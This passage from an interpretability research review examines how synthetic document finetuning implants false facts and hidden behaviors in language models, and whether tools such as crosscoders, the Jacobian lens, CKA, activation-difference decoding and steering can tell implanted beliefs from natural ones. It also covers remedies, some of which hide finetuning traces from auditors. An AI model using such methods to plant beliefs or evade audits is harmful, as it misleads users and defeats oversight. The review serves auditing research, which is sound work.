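Slocum and colleagues used a dictionary trained on the chat-tuned Llama model's activations on general documents and chat conversations, apparently before they implanted any facts. If SDF created a new direction, perhaps one for recently learned baking facts, this dictionary would have no feature for it. The autoencoder would either approximate the direction with old features or leave it out of the reconstruction. EleutherAI, a research group that builds sparse autoencoders, notes that they can't reconstruct a model's activations perfectly, so researchers should compare the reconstruction error on implanted facts with the error on natural ones. A larger error on the implanted facts would suggest that they involve something the dictionary lacks.

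Two dictionaries trained on the same model can also divide up its activations differently, because training starts from random numbers. One might have a single feature for hot ovens, while the other has one for ovens and one for heat. Their Jaccard scores for the same two statements would then differ even though the model is the same. A difference between implanted and natural facts is more credible if it appears in several independently trained dictionaries.

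Crosscoders can get around the missing features by learning one dictionary for two models at once. A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength *f*ⱼ for each feature, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model. If the feature's direction has zero length in one model, the feature contributes nothing to rebuilding that model's activations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat-tuned version and turns the lengths of each feature's two directions into a score from 0 to 1. It classifies features scoring up to 0.1 as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those from 0.9 as chat-only.

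For implanted facts, the two models would be the original and the one trained on synthetic documents. If the cake statements activated only shared features, SDF would have stored the new fact using features the model already had. A feature that exists only in the finetuned model and responds to cake temperatures would suggest that SDF had created a new representation.

But such a feature could easily be an artefact. The original model's activations may contain the same information, which the crosscoder rebuilds there from a combination of other features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* calls this latent decoupling, and finds that most apparently chat-only features had problems of this sort when the crosscoder used the standard sparsity penalty. It proposes using BatchTopK instead, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Even a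 real new feature wouldn't show that the implanted fact is represented unnaturally, because models may also form new features when they learn facts in pretraining. A crosscoder trained on two late pretraining checkpoints would show how often that happens.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For any activation in the middle of the network, the lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text, so nobody has to name features by hand.

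If someone nudges the activation *h*ₗ,ₜ at layer *l* and token *t*, the later layers carry the change forward, and it shifts the final activations at that token and the ones after it. For a small nudge, the shift is approximately the nudge multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. This matrix depends on the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of token positions:

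*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final,ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

The lens then replaces all the later layers with this one matrix:

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ)).

Norm is the model's usual rescaling, and *W*_U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, skips *J*ₗ and applies *W*_U directly, which works in the last layers but often gives nonsense in earlier layers.

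Averaging over prompts picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say and discards how the model uses it in one particular context. The lens can therefore show words that never appear in the output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers. These words can name things the model is using. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps moved the expected answer to first place for 70% of 50 such two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

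In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's output is mostly noise, and in the last few it only predicts the next word. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the useful range as 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

### How prompt-conditioned SDF works

Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to test whether a model registers an implanted fact as false. They mainly studied prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked slot of the prompt.

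Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,280 false facts in 31 domains, from astronomy to video games. For each fact, other models wrote a universe context and up to 500 documents written as if the fact were true. The training objective excludes the slot in front of each document, so the model learns to write text that fits the fact but not to produce the fact itself.

Training on documents alone made the model follow the slot, but also made it mention the slot in its answers. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary instructions in which the slot was missing, empty or filled with an irrelevant fact, and used the original model's answers to them. These examples teach the model to behave normally when the slot has no bearing on the question. They trained the main version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 526,740 examples covering 1,025 facts. Documents made up 94.4% of the examples.

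The method works better with more training facts. On simple questions about facts held out of training, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. In a second version, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning (RL) to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing its prompt. For comparison, they trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about one fact.

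### Counting words for falsity

Behavior can't show whether such a model accepts the fact or has only learned to go along with the slot. Sutradhar and Roger reasoned that a model repeating something it takes to be false would tend to have words of doubt in its activations. They fitted one Jacobian lens on the original Qwen3-8B and applied it to all the models. At each token and layer, they counted how many of the lens's ten highest-scoring words were on a list of falsity words. The list has 15 English words, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, because Qwen's activations often decode into Chinese. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of 36, well within the range where the lens works.

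The first readings were taken while the models answered questions. The original model's readings contained many more falsity words when its prompt included a false fact than when it included no fact. An SDF model's readings contained few falsity words for the fact it was trained on but many for other false facts. For the prompt-conditioned models, with and without RL, the readings contained about as few falsity words when the fact in the slot was false as when it was true.

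The original model doesn't go along with false facts, so Sutradhar and Roger had it read answers written by the prompt-conditioned model. This complicates the comparison, because some of the falsity words in the original model could be a reaction to an answer it would not have given. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude can similarly have an internal "BUT" when researchers write words for it that go against its preferences.

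Readings taken at the end of the slot avoid this problem because the model has read the fact but not yet an answer. The table gives the average number of falsity words among the top ten.

| Model | Fact in the slot | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF | False facts that other SDF models were trained on | 0.324 |
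| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary SDF changes more than the model's answers. When the SDF model processes its implanted fact, it shows no more signs of falsity than the original model shows for a true fact. It still shows many such signs for other falsehoods, so training hasn't simply stopped it from representing falsity in words.

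Finetuning could also have shifted the model's representations so that a lens fitted on the original model no longer reads them correctly. Sutradhar and Roger checked this by fitting a separate lens on each trained model. The results barely changed, and the gap between false and true facts in the slot was at most 0.004 for every trained model.

### A general drop in falsity words

The low readings for the prompt-conditioned models have a less favorable explanation. Sutradhar and Roger also tested plainly false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, placing them either in the slot or alone in the system prompt.

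| Model | In the slot | In the system prompt without the slot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Trained models | 0.00–0.01 | 0.31–0.34 |

Training removed about four fifths of the falsity words even without the slot, and nearly all of them with it. The models may have come to accept whatever the slot contains, or they may have learned not to assess it. If a model never assesses the slot's contents, a false fact would produce the same low reading as a fact the model believes.

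Testing the true fact that the implant replaced would help separate these explanations. If the model accepts that cakes bake at 450°F, falsity words should appear when it reads "Cakes bake at 350°F" elsewhere in the conversation. If it has only stopped assessing the temperature, 350°F should still register as true. Slocum and colleagues' implanted belief rate includes this kind of requirement, since the probe's classification of both statements has to flip.

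Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of "real", which gives some idea of how far the loss of scepticism spreads. For 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, the average was 0.008 for the original model, 0.116 for the prompt-conditioned model and 0.343 for the single-fact SDF models. All of them remained confident that real things were real. Oddly, the ordinary SDF models had become much more likely to call invented things real, though their falsity readings are otherwise the more convincing ones. This general credulity could explain some of the reduced doubt about an implanted fact, but not all of it, because these models still had falsity words for other false facts.

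### Doubt that the readout would not detect

The word list covers falsity but not pretence. Its English words include "untrue" and "bogus" but not "fictional", "hypothetical", "supposedly" or "pretend". Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's activations mark its answers as fictional when it plays another character, and Slocum and colleagues' probe aligned with a feature for hypothetical scenarios. A model that treats 450°F as part of a game could therefore easily pass the falsity readout. Adding words for pretence to the list would be easy, but the lens scores single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express, such as "only according to the prompt".

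A more serious concern is that a model can hold information without any word for it appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation by a combination of at most about 25 of the lens's word directions, and call this part of the activation the J-space. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. In one experiment, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence, because the information it needed for those tasks was elsewhere in the activation.

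According to Anthropic's summary of this research, a model can recall simple facts without the J-space, the part that the lens reads. The knowledge that cakes bake at 350°F could therefore survive outside the J-space, where a truth probe might still find it. An obvious next step would be to run a truth probe and the lens on the same activations.

The lens may be more useful on two-step questions, where the intermediate step does tend to appear. If a model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the lens should show "Tokyo" when someone asks which language people speak in his city. A researcher could then compare how early and how strongly the intermediate word appears for implanted and natural facts. This would test whether the model uses implanted facts the way it uses natural ones, which the absence of words like "wrong" cannot show.

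Training may also change what a model tends to say about a claim before it changes anything else. Prompt-conditioned SDF trains the model on text that takes the fact for granted, and a final editing pass removed hedging from the documents. This should make the model less likely to follow the fact with "false", and that likelihood is roughly what the lens measures. The readout still has some value, though. In the two-step questions, the J-space part of an intermediate concept held only 10% to 15% of its variance, yet swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. So if falsity words disappear from the J-space, the model has probably also stopped using them when it reasons.

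Low readings do not guarantee a stable belief, though. Sutradhar and Roger tested 80 facts in four conversations each, telling the models twice that reliable sources contradicted the fact.

| Model | Still held the fact | Correlation between falsity reading and holding the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | Too few cases |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 47% | +0.03 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF with RL | 55% | −0.37 |

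The prompt-conditioned model gave up the fact in more than half of the conversations, even though it had almost no falsity words. Its readings also didn't predict which facts it would give up, perhaps because they were all so close to zero. After RL, the readings did predict this to some extent, so the small differences that remain aren't pure noise.

Model size is another reason for caution. Sutradhar and Roger took these readings on a model with 8 billion parameters. When they applied the method to the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the model often acted on the fact in the slot, but it acted on the fact without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. When a model cites the prompt, its output already shows where the fact came from, so a lens is hardly needed to detect this.

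### Explanations in full sentences

Some newer tools translate activations into sentences, which could express kinds of doubt that single words miss. Anthropic builds a natural language autoencoder by training one copy of Claude to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Training favors descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. Activation oracles are language models trained to explain activations in free text. Sutradhar and Roger mention both as related work but use the Jacobian lens for their own tests.

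For an implanted fact, such a tool might distinguish "a fact about baking" from "a claim that the prompt says to accept". But an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that every statement in the description is right. The description can also reflect what the describing model has learned. If it has learned that cakes bake at 350°F, it could label 450°F a mistake even when the activation contains no sign of doubt. A researcher could check for this by implanting the same fact in a copy of the describing model and seeing whether its descriptions change.

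## How similar are the activations overall, and what changes on unrelated text?

Overall similarity scores are weak evidence of whether a model represents an implanted fact like a natural one. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used score, is unaffected by a shift in activations that is the same for every input, and narrow finetuning (training on a single topic or behavior) produces roughly such a shift. Researchers can identify the implanted topic from this shift even when the model is processing unrelated text. SDF can also make a model more likely to treat invented things as real. Most remedies for these side effects somewhat weaken the implanted belief or behavior.

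### Comparing whole sets of activations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the whole activation, whereas probes, features and circuits each single out particular directions or components. A researcher runs a model on *n* statements and measures the distance between the activations for every pair of statements, which gives an *n*-by-*n* table. A second model, or a second set of statements, gives another table, and the RSA score is the correlation between the entries of the two tables. The score is high if, for example, statements about cakes are close to statements about biscuits and far from statements about gravity in both tables.

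Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on a similar principle. The activations from the first run form the rows of a matrix *X*, and those from the second run form the rows of *Y*. Centring means subtracting each column's average from that column. Then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Its numerator equals the sum of (*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ)(*y*ᵢ·*y*ⱼ) over all pairs of rows *i* and *j*, so CKA also compares two tables of pairwise similarities.

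Both measures require row *i* in one set to correspond to row *i* in the other. This is easy when two models read the same statements. To compare implanted facts with natural ones inside a single model, a researcher has to pair them, for example "Cakes bake at 450°F" with "Biscuits bake at 425°F", and the score depends on the pairing.

CKA ignores rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and constant shifts of the activations. RSA ignores the same changes if it uses straight-line distances, but a version based on cosines responds to shifts because it measures angles from the origin. Ignoring rotation makes sense for two models trained separately, since their directions need not match, but it makes less sense for a model and its finetuned copy. Suppose finetuning reversed the sign of every activation's component along the truth direction, so that a probe from the original model now classified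 all true statements as false. CKA would still be exactly 1, because that change is a reflection.

Large differences between statements also dominate CKA, so it can miss changes in small ones. Suppose activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with a variance of 100 for writing style and 1 for truth. If finetuning completely scrambled the truth direction and left style alone, CKA would be 100²/(100² + 1), or about 0.9999. A single outlier can also make CKA very low. With 1,000 statements whose activations vary equally in 100 directions, moving one statement's activations far enough away lowers CKA to about 0.01, even though the other 999 haven't changed.

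Small samples also inflate CKA. If *X* and *Y* contain only independent random numbers, with *n* rows and *p* columns each, CKA is about *p*/(*p* + *n*). For 40 statements and the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, that is 0.995. Real activations are much less evenly spread than random numbers, so the inflation would be smaller, but a score of 0.95 on a few dozen implanted facts could still reflect no real similarity. A simple check is to shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that the pairs no longer match, and see how far the score falls.

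### A shift that CKA cannot register

In an invented model, each activation has only two numbers, and the first represents baking. Finetuning adds the constant vector (3, 0) to every activation.

| Statement | Before | After | After, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast makes dough rise | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Paris is in France | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ice floats on water | (−1, −1) | (2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

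The activations before finetuning average zero, so centring doesn't change them. After finetuning they average (3, 0), and subtracting that gives the original numbers, so *X* and *Y* are identical. The entries of *X*ᵀ*X* are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10, so CKA = 10/(√10 × √10) = 1.

But the model has changed. If a later layer makes it mention baking whenever the first number exceeds 0.5, all three statements will now trigger this, where only the yeast statement did before.

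The probes in earlier sections also cannot detect a constant shift if researchers train and test them inside the finetuned model. Every activation there contains the same extra vector, so no probe can use it to separate implanted facts from natural ones. (If researchers instead reuse a truth probe from the original model, a shift *c* changes all its scores by the same amount, *w·c*, and some statements could cross the threshold.) An implanted fact could thus be indistinguishable from natural facts within its own model, even though a comparison with the original model reveals the finetuning.

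### Reading the shift on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found such shifts in 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the 20 with false facts, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. At each position *j*, they averaged the difference:

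δ̄ⱼ = average of (*h*_finetuned,ⱼ − *h*_original,ⱼ).

This equals the difference between the two models' average activations, so it is exactly what centring throws away.

They decoded the difference in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, uses a prompt of repeated words, such as "cat → cat". Inserting a scaled copy of δ̄ at the last token makes the model "repeat" whatever the vector represents. A grader model judged between 20% and 80% of the 20 most probable tokens relevant to the finetuning, depending on the model and kind of organism. For a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, finetuned on the false cake-baking facts, the top token was "Culinary". These percentages are slightly high because they come from the best of the five positions, but the same procedure found far fewer relevant tokens in the two models' average activations before subtraction.

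The second way was to add a scaled δ̄ to the finetuned model's activations while it generated text. When the researchers asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced something closer to instructions for baking a cake. Across the organisms, outputs generated this way resembled the finetuning data much more than ordinary outputs did.

To check that they weren't overinterpreting these results, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the training objective. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. For implanted facts, an answer needed to identify only the general topic, such as cake-baking advice, to get a 2, but had to include particular claims, such as the 450°F oven, to get a higher grade.

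| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Decoded differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

So the shift usually revealed the topic and sometimes the details. It doesn't show whether the model treats the claim as true. A model that had learned to treat 450°F as a notorious baking error might well have the same bias towards baking.

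Not all training leaves so strong a shift. The researchers found little or no trace of one after broad chat training, and a weaker one after training for a particular domain. They also compared five kinds of SDF model with the model as it was before chat training, so that the difference included everything learned in chat training. The agent did about as well as in the earlier comparison. Finetuning on a single topic, done last, evidently affected the average activation more than all of the chat training did.

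Natural facts should not leave a trace like this. Pretraining text covers topics as varied as cakes, football and tax law, so a constant bias towards baking would hurt the model's predictions on nearly everything else. If every document in SDF is about baking, the same bias doesn't hurt predictions during training, and it helps from the first word.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing the shift. At every token, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

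*h̃* = *P* *h*_original + (*I* − *P*) *h*_finetuned, where *P* = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖².

The matrix *P* keeps only the component along δ̄. Replacing that component worsened predictions of the synthetic documents in three small models with implanted facts. In the Qwen and Llama models, it improved predictions of ordinary web text, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. In Gemma, it made web text slightly harder to predict, but so did replacing components along randomly chosen differences. Gemma's activations had changed so much overall that almost any replacement was disruptive.

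Slocum and colleagues obtained similar results with their own SDF models. They implanted six facts in separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, using plain synthetic documents without web pages or the masked tag, and averaged the difference at layer 15 over 2,000 samples of web text. Both decoding and steering brought out material about the implanted fact from unrelated text.

### Salience in behavior

The same bias appears in what the models write. Slocum and colleagues tested this with a false story in which Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and easily won the support of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee. Some of their questions were close to the topic, such as how the FDA evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. Others were distantly related, such as what to consider before a career in healthcare policy. The rest were unrelated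 but contained words that might prompt the model to bring up the story. For example, when a user writing a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson asked for help making committee votes moving, the model suggested a scene in which a doctor whose sister had died of ALS reads the Relyvrio results.

They counted any mention of the drug or the vote, whether or not it agreed with the false story. Models trained only on synthetic documents brought up the topic much more often than the original model. The count therefore measures how readily the topic comes up. Like the activation difference, it doesn't measure whether the model believes the claim.

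The distinction matters for one test of belief, in which the researchers told a model that it had recently learned something false and asked what it was. The model sometimes named the implanted fact, but it did so about equally often when told that it had learned something true. It gave the fact in answer to either question because the fact was salient, so its answer to the first question isn't evidence that it knew the fact was false.

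Asking a single question of this kind often failed, and questioning worked better when a second model helped over a four-turn conversation. Asking about surprising beliefs was more effective because the documents were written as if the facts were surprising, so Slocum and colleagues advise anyone building model organisms to keep the document writer from calling the facts surprising.

### Remedies and what they cost in belief

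Mixing ordinary web text into the training data addresses the cause directly, because a constant bias towards baking then worsens predictions on a good part of that data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. Adding just 4,000 weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of synthetic documents and web texts, no agent averaged above grade 2, though some relevant words never disappeared from the traces in Qwen3-1.7B.

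How much the web text weakened the implanted belief depended on the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, only 4,000 web texts were enough to remove the traces, but they also weakened the belief noticeably. The belief weakened less in Qwen and Gemma. Slocum and colleagues, whose main model has 70 billion parameters, report that mixing equal amounts of web text and synthetic documents had no strong effect on the depth of belief. A larger model may have room to learn both, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

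The model sees the masked tag at the start of every synthetic document about cakes and never before a web page, so it can learn to lean towards baking only after the tag. Slocum and colleagues found that combining the tag with web text was the best compromise of those they tried, and almost eliminated the model's ability to name its implanted fact. Salience rose without the web text. Leaving the tag unmasked weakened belief, especially on questions about the fact's indirect consequences.

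The tag may only hide the shift. If the model has learned to lean towards baking after the tag, putting the tag in front of unrelated text should bring the shift back. An auditor who doesn't know about the tag wouldn't think to try this, so the tag is still useful for building a test of auditing tools. It helps less if the goal is to store the fact the way pretraining would have.

Using fewer documents is the remedy that takes the least compute. Cutting the number from 40,000 to 8,000 strongly reduced salience but also weakened belief. How much that matters depends on the fact. In related tests, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Belief in plausible facts was already well established at 10,000, while belief in egregious ones kept increasing. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, combining 8,000 documents with additional web text reduced the traces in the activations without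 weakening belief, but training on the extra text took considerably more compute.

They tried several other changes, including masking the first third of each document or adding a masked summary of it, and some of these reduced belief. Training on invented conversations about the fact, mixed with general chat data, worked well. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on web text also worked well, but only when its weight was 100 to 1,000 instead of the usual 1, and even then the tag worked better. Models trained with the final recipe still mentioned the implanted topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

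### Real or fictional?

A model may also become more credulous about things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measure this with questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", where tavoxidine is a name they made up. They compare the probabilities of the two possible endings:

*b*(*e*) = average of *P*(real) / (*P*(real) + *P*(fictional)),

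where *e* is the person, place or thing in question and the average runs over seven wordings and several system prompts. (They first adjust each probability for the number of tokens in the ending.) About 150 names fall into three groups. Some are real, like penicillin, some come from well-known fiction, like Harry Potter, and some are completely made up.

The separation is the average *b* for real things minus the average *b* for made-up or fictional ones. Nutter and colleagues call any loss of separation "reality drift". An ideal implant would raise *b* for the things its documents describe and leave it unchanged for everything else.

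The first test used Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B with four hidden behaviors from AuditBench, before the models were trained to conceal them. SDF cut the separation between real and made-up things from 87.4 to 31.4 points in Qwen and from 78.0 to 22.6 in Llama. The probability the Qwen models assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

Ordinary false facts reduced separation less. When Nutter and colleagues implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B, separation fell from 87.3 to 67.4. One possible reason is that documents about a hidden behavior are full of invented companies and AI systems, all presented as real. A model trained on thousands of these documents might generalize to other unfamiliar names, while a story about oven temperatures contains fewer such names to generalize from.

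Sutradhar and Roger's comparison of invented things in the previous section used a shorter version of the test, with three wordings and three system prompts. Their models scored within noise of the original model on three general benchmarks, even the ordinary SDF models, which had become much worse at telling what is real. Good scores on general benchmarks are therefore not enough to show that a finetuned model has kept this ability.

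Truth probes also show the drift, but mostly in the scores for real things, whereas the direct questions showed it mostly for made-up ones. Nutter and colleagues trained probes on unrelated facts and applied them to statements that a given thing exists. In Qwen, the gap between real and made-up things shrank from 30.0 points to 9.7, with real things losing 16 points and made-up things gaining only 5. Either the probe and the questions measure different things, or SDF made the probe less accurate on everything, as in the LessWrong experiments. In both cases, a researcher who finds that an implanted claim scores like a natural truth should check whether natural truths still score as they did before SDF.

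### Grafting a belief onto a finished model

Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF does this damage by interfering with post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They propose training on the synthetic documents before that stage. This would normally require repeating all of the post-training, but their method, grafting, reuses the existing post-training.

Let θ_base be the weights after pretraining and θ_post the weights of the finished assistant. Ordinary SDF starts from θ_post and learns a change to it. Grafting starts from θ_base, learns a change Δ from the same documents, and adds it to the assistant:

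θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base).

The right-hand side starts with the pretrained model's weights, adds the changes from training on the documents, and then adds the changes from post-training. The result would match the full procedure if post-training changed the weights in the same way whether or not the model had been trained on the documents first. That can't be exactly true, so grafting is an approximation.

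The table gives the results for the five false claims in Qwen3-14B, all out of 100. The capability score is the average of scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use. The last column shows how decisively the model prefers one item to another, where 0 would mean that it is equally likely to choose either item in every pair.

| Model | Belief in the claims | Real vs made-up separation | Capability | Decisiveness |
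|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary SDF | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary SDF, stopped early | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

Grafting implanted the claims a little less firmly than ordinary SDF and did far less harm. By these averages, it avoided about two thirds of the reality drift, though the paper's text gives 73%. A weaker implant might do less damage simply by being weaker, so the third row shows ordinary SDF stopped at about the same level of belief as grafting. Stopping early didn't help, and separation was even lower than at the end of training.

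For the hidden behaviors, the trade-off was worse. Grafted Llama models believed in the invented things the documents described, but they scored only 42.5 for showing the behavior, compared with 74.6 for ordinary SDF. For Qwen, the gap was only 7 points.

The masked tag also reduced reality drift in these experiments. The average chance the models gave that made-up things were real fell from 58.8% to 27.7% with ordinary SDF, and from 23.2% to 9.7% with grafting. The tag also weakened the behavior, by about 13 points with ordinary SDF and 10 with grafting. Slocum and colleagues report a smaller drop from the tag, but they measured belief in facts, and tying a hidden quirk to a trigger probably makes a model less likely to act it out unprompted than tying a fact to a trigger makes it less likely to believe the fact. Since their recipe includes the tag, their models may have drifted less than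 the ordinary SDF models here.

Nutter and colleagues also trained a model that learned the implanted material before it became an assistant, which is close to the ideal comparison described at the start. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3-14B on a mixture of web text and documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. They trained a control model on only web text before the same post-training. The model trained on the documents believed in the invented things they described at 94% or 95%, as the SDF and grafted models did, but its belief in other made-up things was only 5 points higher than the control's. So a model can learn false material thoroughly without becoming generally credulous, and the drift is characteristic of implanting the material late.

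Grafting only partly reproduced this. The grafted model gave made-up things a 50% chance of being real, compared with 61% after ordinary SDF, but this was still a much larger rise than the small one in the model trained early. The difference between grafting and ordinary SDF was larger on grade-school mathematics, where ordinary SDF reduced the score from 82% to 3% and the grafted model scored 65%.

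Experiments on OLMo-3-32B, whose developers published checkpoints from every stage, support the explanation that the damage comes from training a model that has already had some post-training. Changes learned before any post-training left the finished assistant's separation at 69.5, close to its original 72.1. Changes learned at any later stage lowered it to between 41.8 and 48.7, even when they were learned on an early post-training checkpoint and then grafted onto the finished assistant. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, grafting avoided only 37% of the drift, based on a single training run.

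The model trained early would also be a much better reference for CKA than a set of natural facts. Researchers can run it and the SDF model on the same statements about the implanted material, which avoids the pairing problem. Comparing it with a second model trained early from a different random seed would show how high a score to expect. Researchers would still need to report the average shift separately, because CKA would not detect it in this comparison either.

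## Do implanted and natural facts respond alike to steering?

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of implanted and natural facts under steering, so the answer is unknown. For natural facts, pushing activations along a truth direction can make a model call true statements false and false ones true. The same experiment would be fairly easy to run on implanted facts, but the results would be harder to interpret because the model's judgments of two facts represented in the same way can flip at different steering strengths, and a strong enough push makes any two facts look alike.

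If the model represents the implanted claim "cakes bake at 450°F" the way it represents a natural fact, the same steering along a truth direction should change its true-or-false answers about both in the same way. Unlike probing, steering tests whether the model uses the direction, because it can change the model's answers only if later layers respond to it.

### Steering natural facts

Marks and Tegmark took directions from probes trained on one topic and used them to change how LLaMA-2 labelled statements on another. Their prompt contained a wrong Spanish translation labelled FALSE, a correct one labelled TRUE, and a third for the model to label. They added the probe's direction θ to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted θ if it was true. They did this in the layers they had identified in earlier swapping experiments. They scaled θ so that adding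 it would shift the probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one.

Let *D* be P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), averaged over many statements. The normalized indirect effect for false statements is

NIE = (*D*_false, pushed − *D*_false) / (*D*_true − *D*_false).

Suppose *D* is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the push raises *D* for the false statements to 0.3. The NIE is then 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the push had no effect, and 1 means the model labels falsehoods TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths. The table gives some of the results, with arrows showing the direction of the push.

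| Probe's training statements | Type of probe | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
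| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The logistic regression and mass-mean probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model their effects on making false statements look true differed by a factor of almost six. A direction can therefore classify statements accurately but have little effect on whether the model judges them true. In the 70B model the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression was slightly better at making true statements look false.

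The last row complicates using this test on implanted facts. Its probe was trained on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings and classified truth poorly, yet steering with its direction made the model treat false statements as true, with an NIE of about 0.7. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happens because true Spanish translations are also much likelier text than false ones. SDF also makes the implanted claim likelier text, so a researcher should repeat the test with a likelihood direction and check whether the truth direction has a larger effect.

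The effects of steering also depend on whether the model initially treats a statement as true or false. In the 70B model, most truth directions moved true statements further than false ones. A fair test would therefore compare the implanted claim, 450°F, if the model now accepts it, with natural truths when both are steered towards false. It would compare the displaced claim, 350°F, with natural falsehoods when both are steered towards true.

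### Comparing response curves

A single push gives one number per fact, while a range of pushes gives a curve. The researcher adds α*v* to the activation at the end of the statement, where *v* points from true towards false, and records the margin

*m*(α) = logit(TRUE) − logit(FALSE).

A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. A positive margin means TRUE has the higher logit. Here is an invented case in which both margins fall by 1 for each unit of α.

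| α | Margin of implanted fact | Margin of natural fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 |

The implanted fact reaches the flip point at α = 2 and the natural one at α = 4. The slopes are equal, so the two facts are equally sensitive to the truth direction. The implanted fact flips earlier because the model's confidence in it was lower before steering. Recording only the flip points could make the implanted fact seem twice as sensitive.

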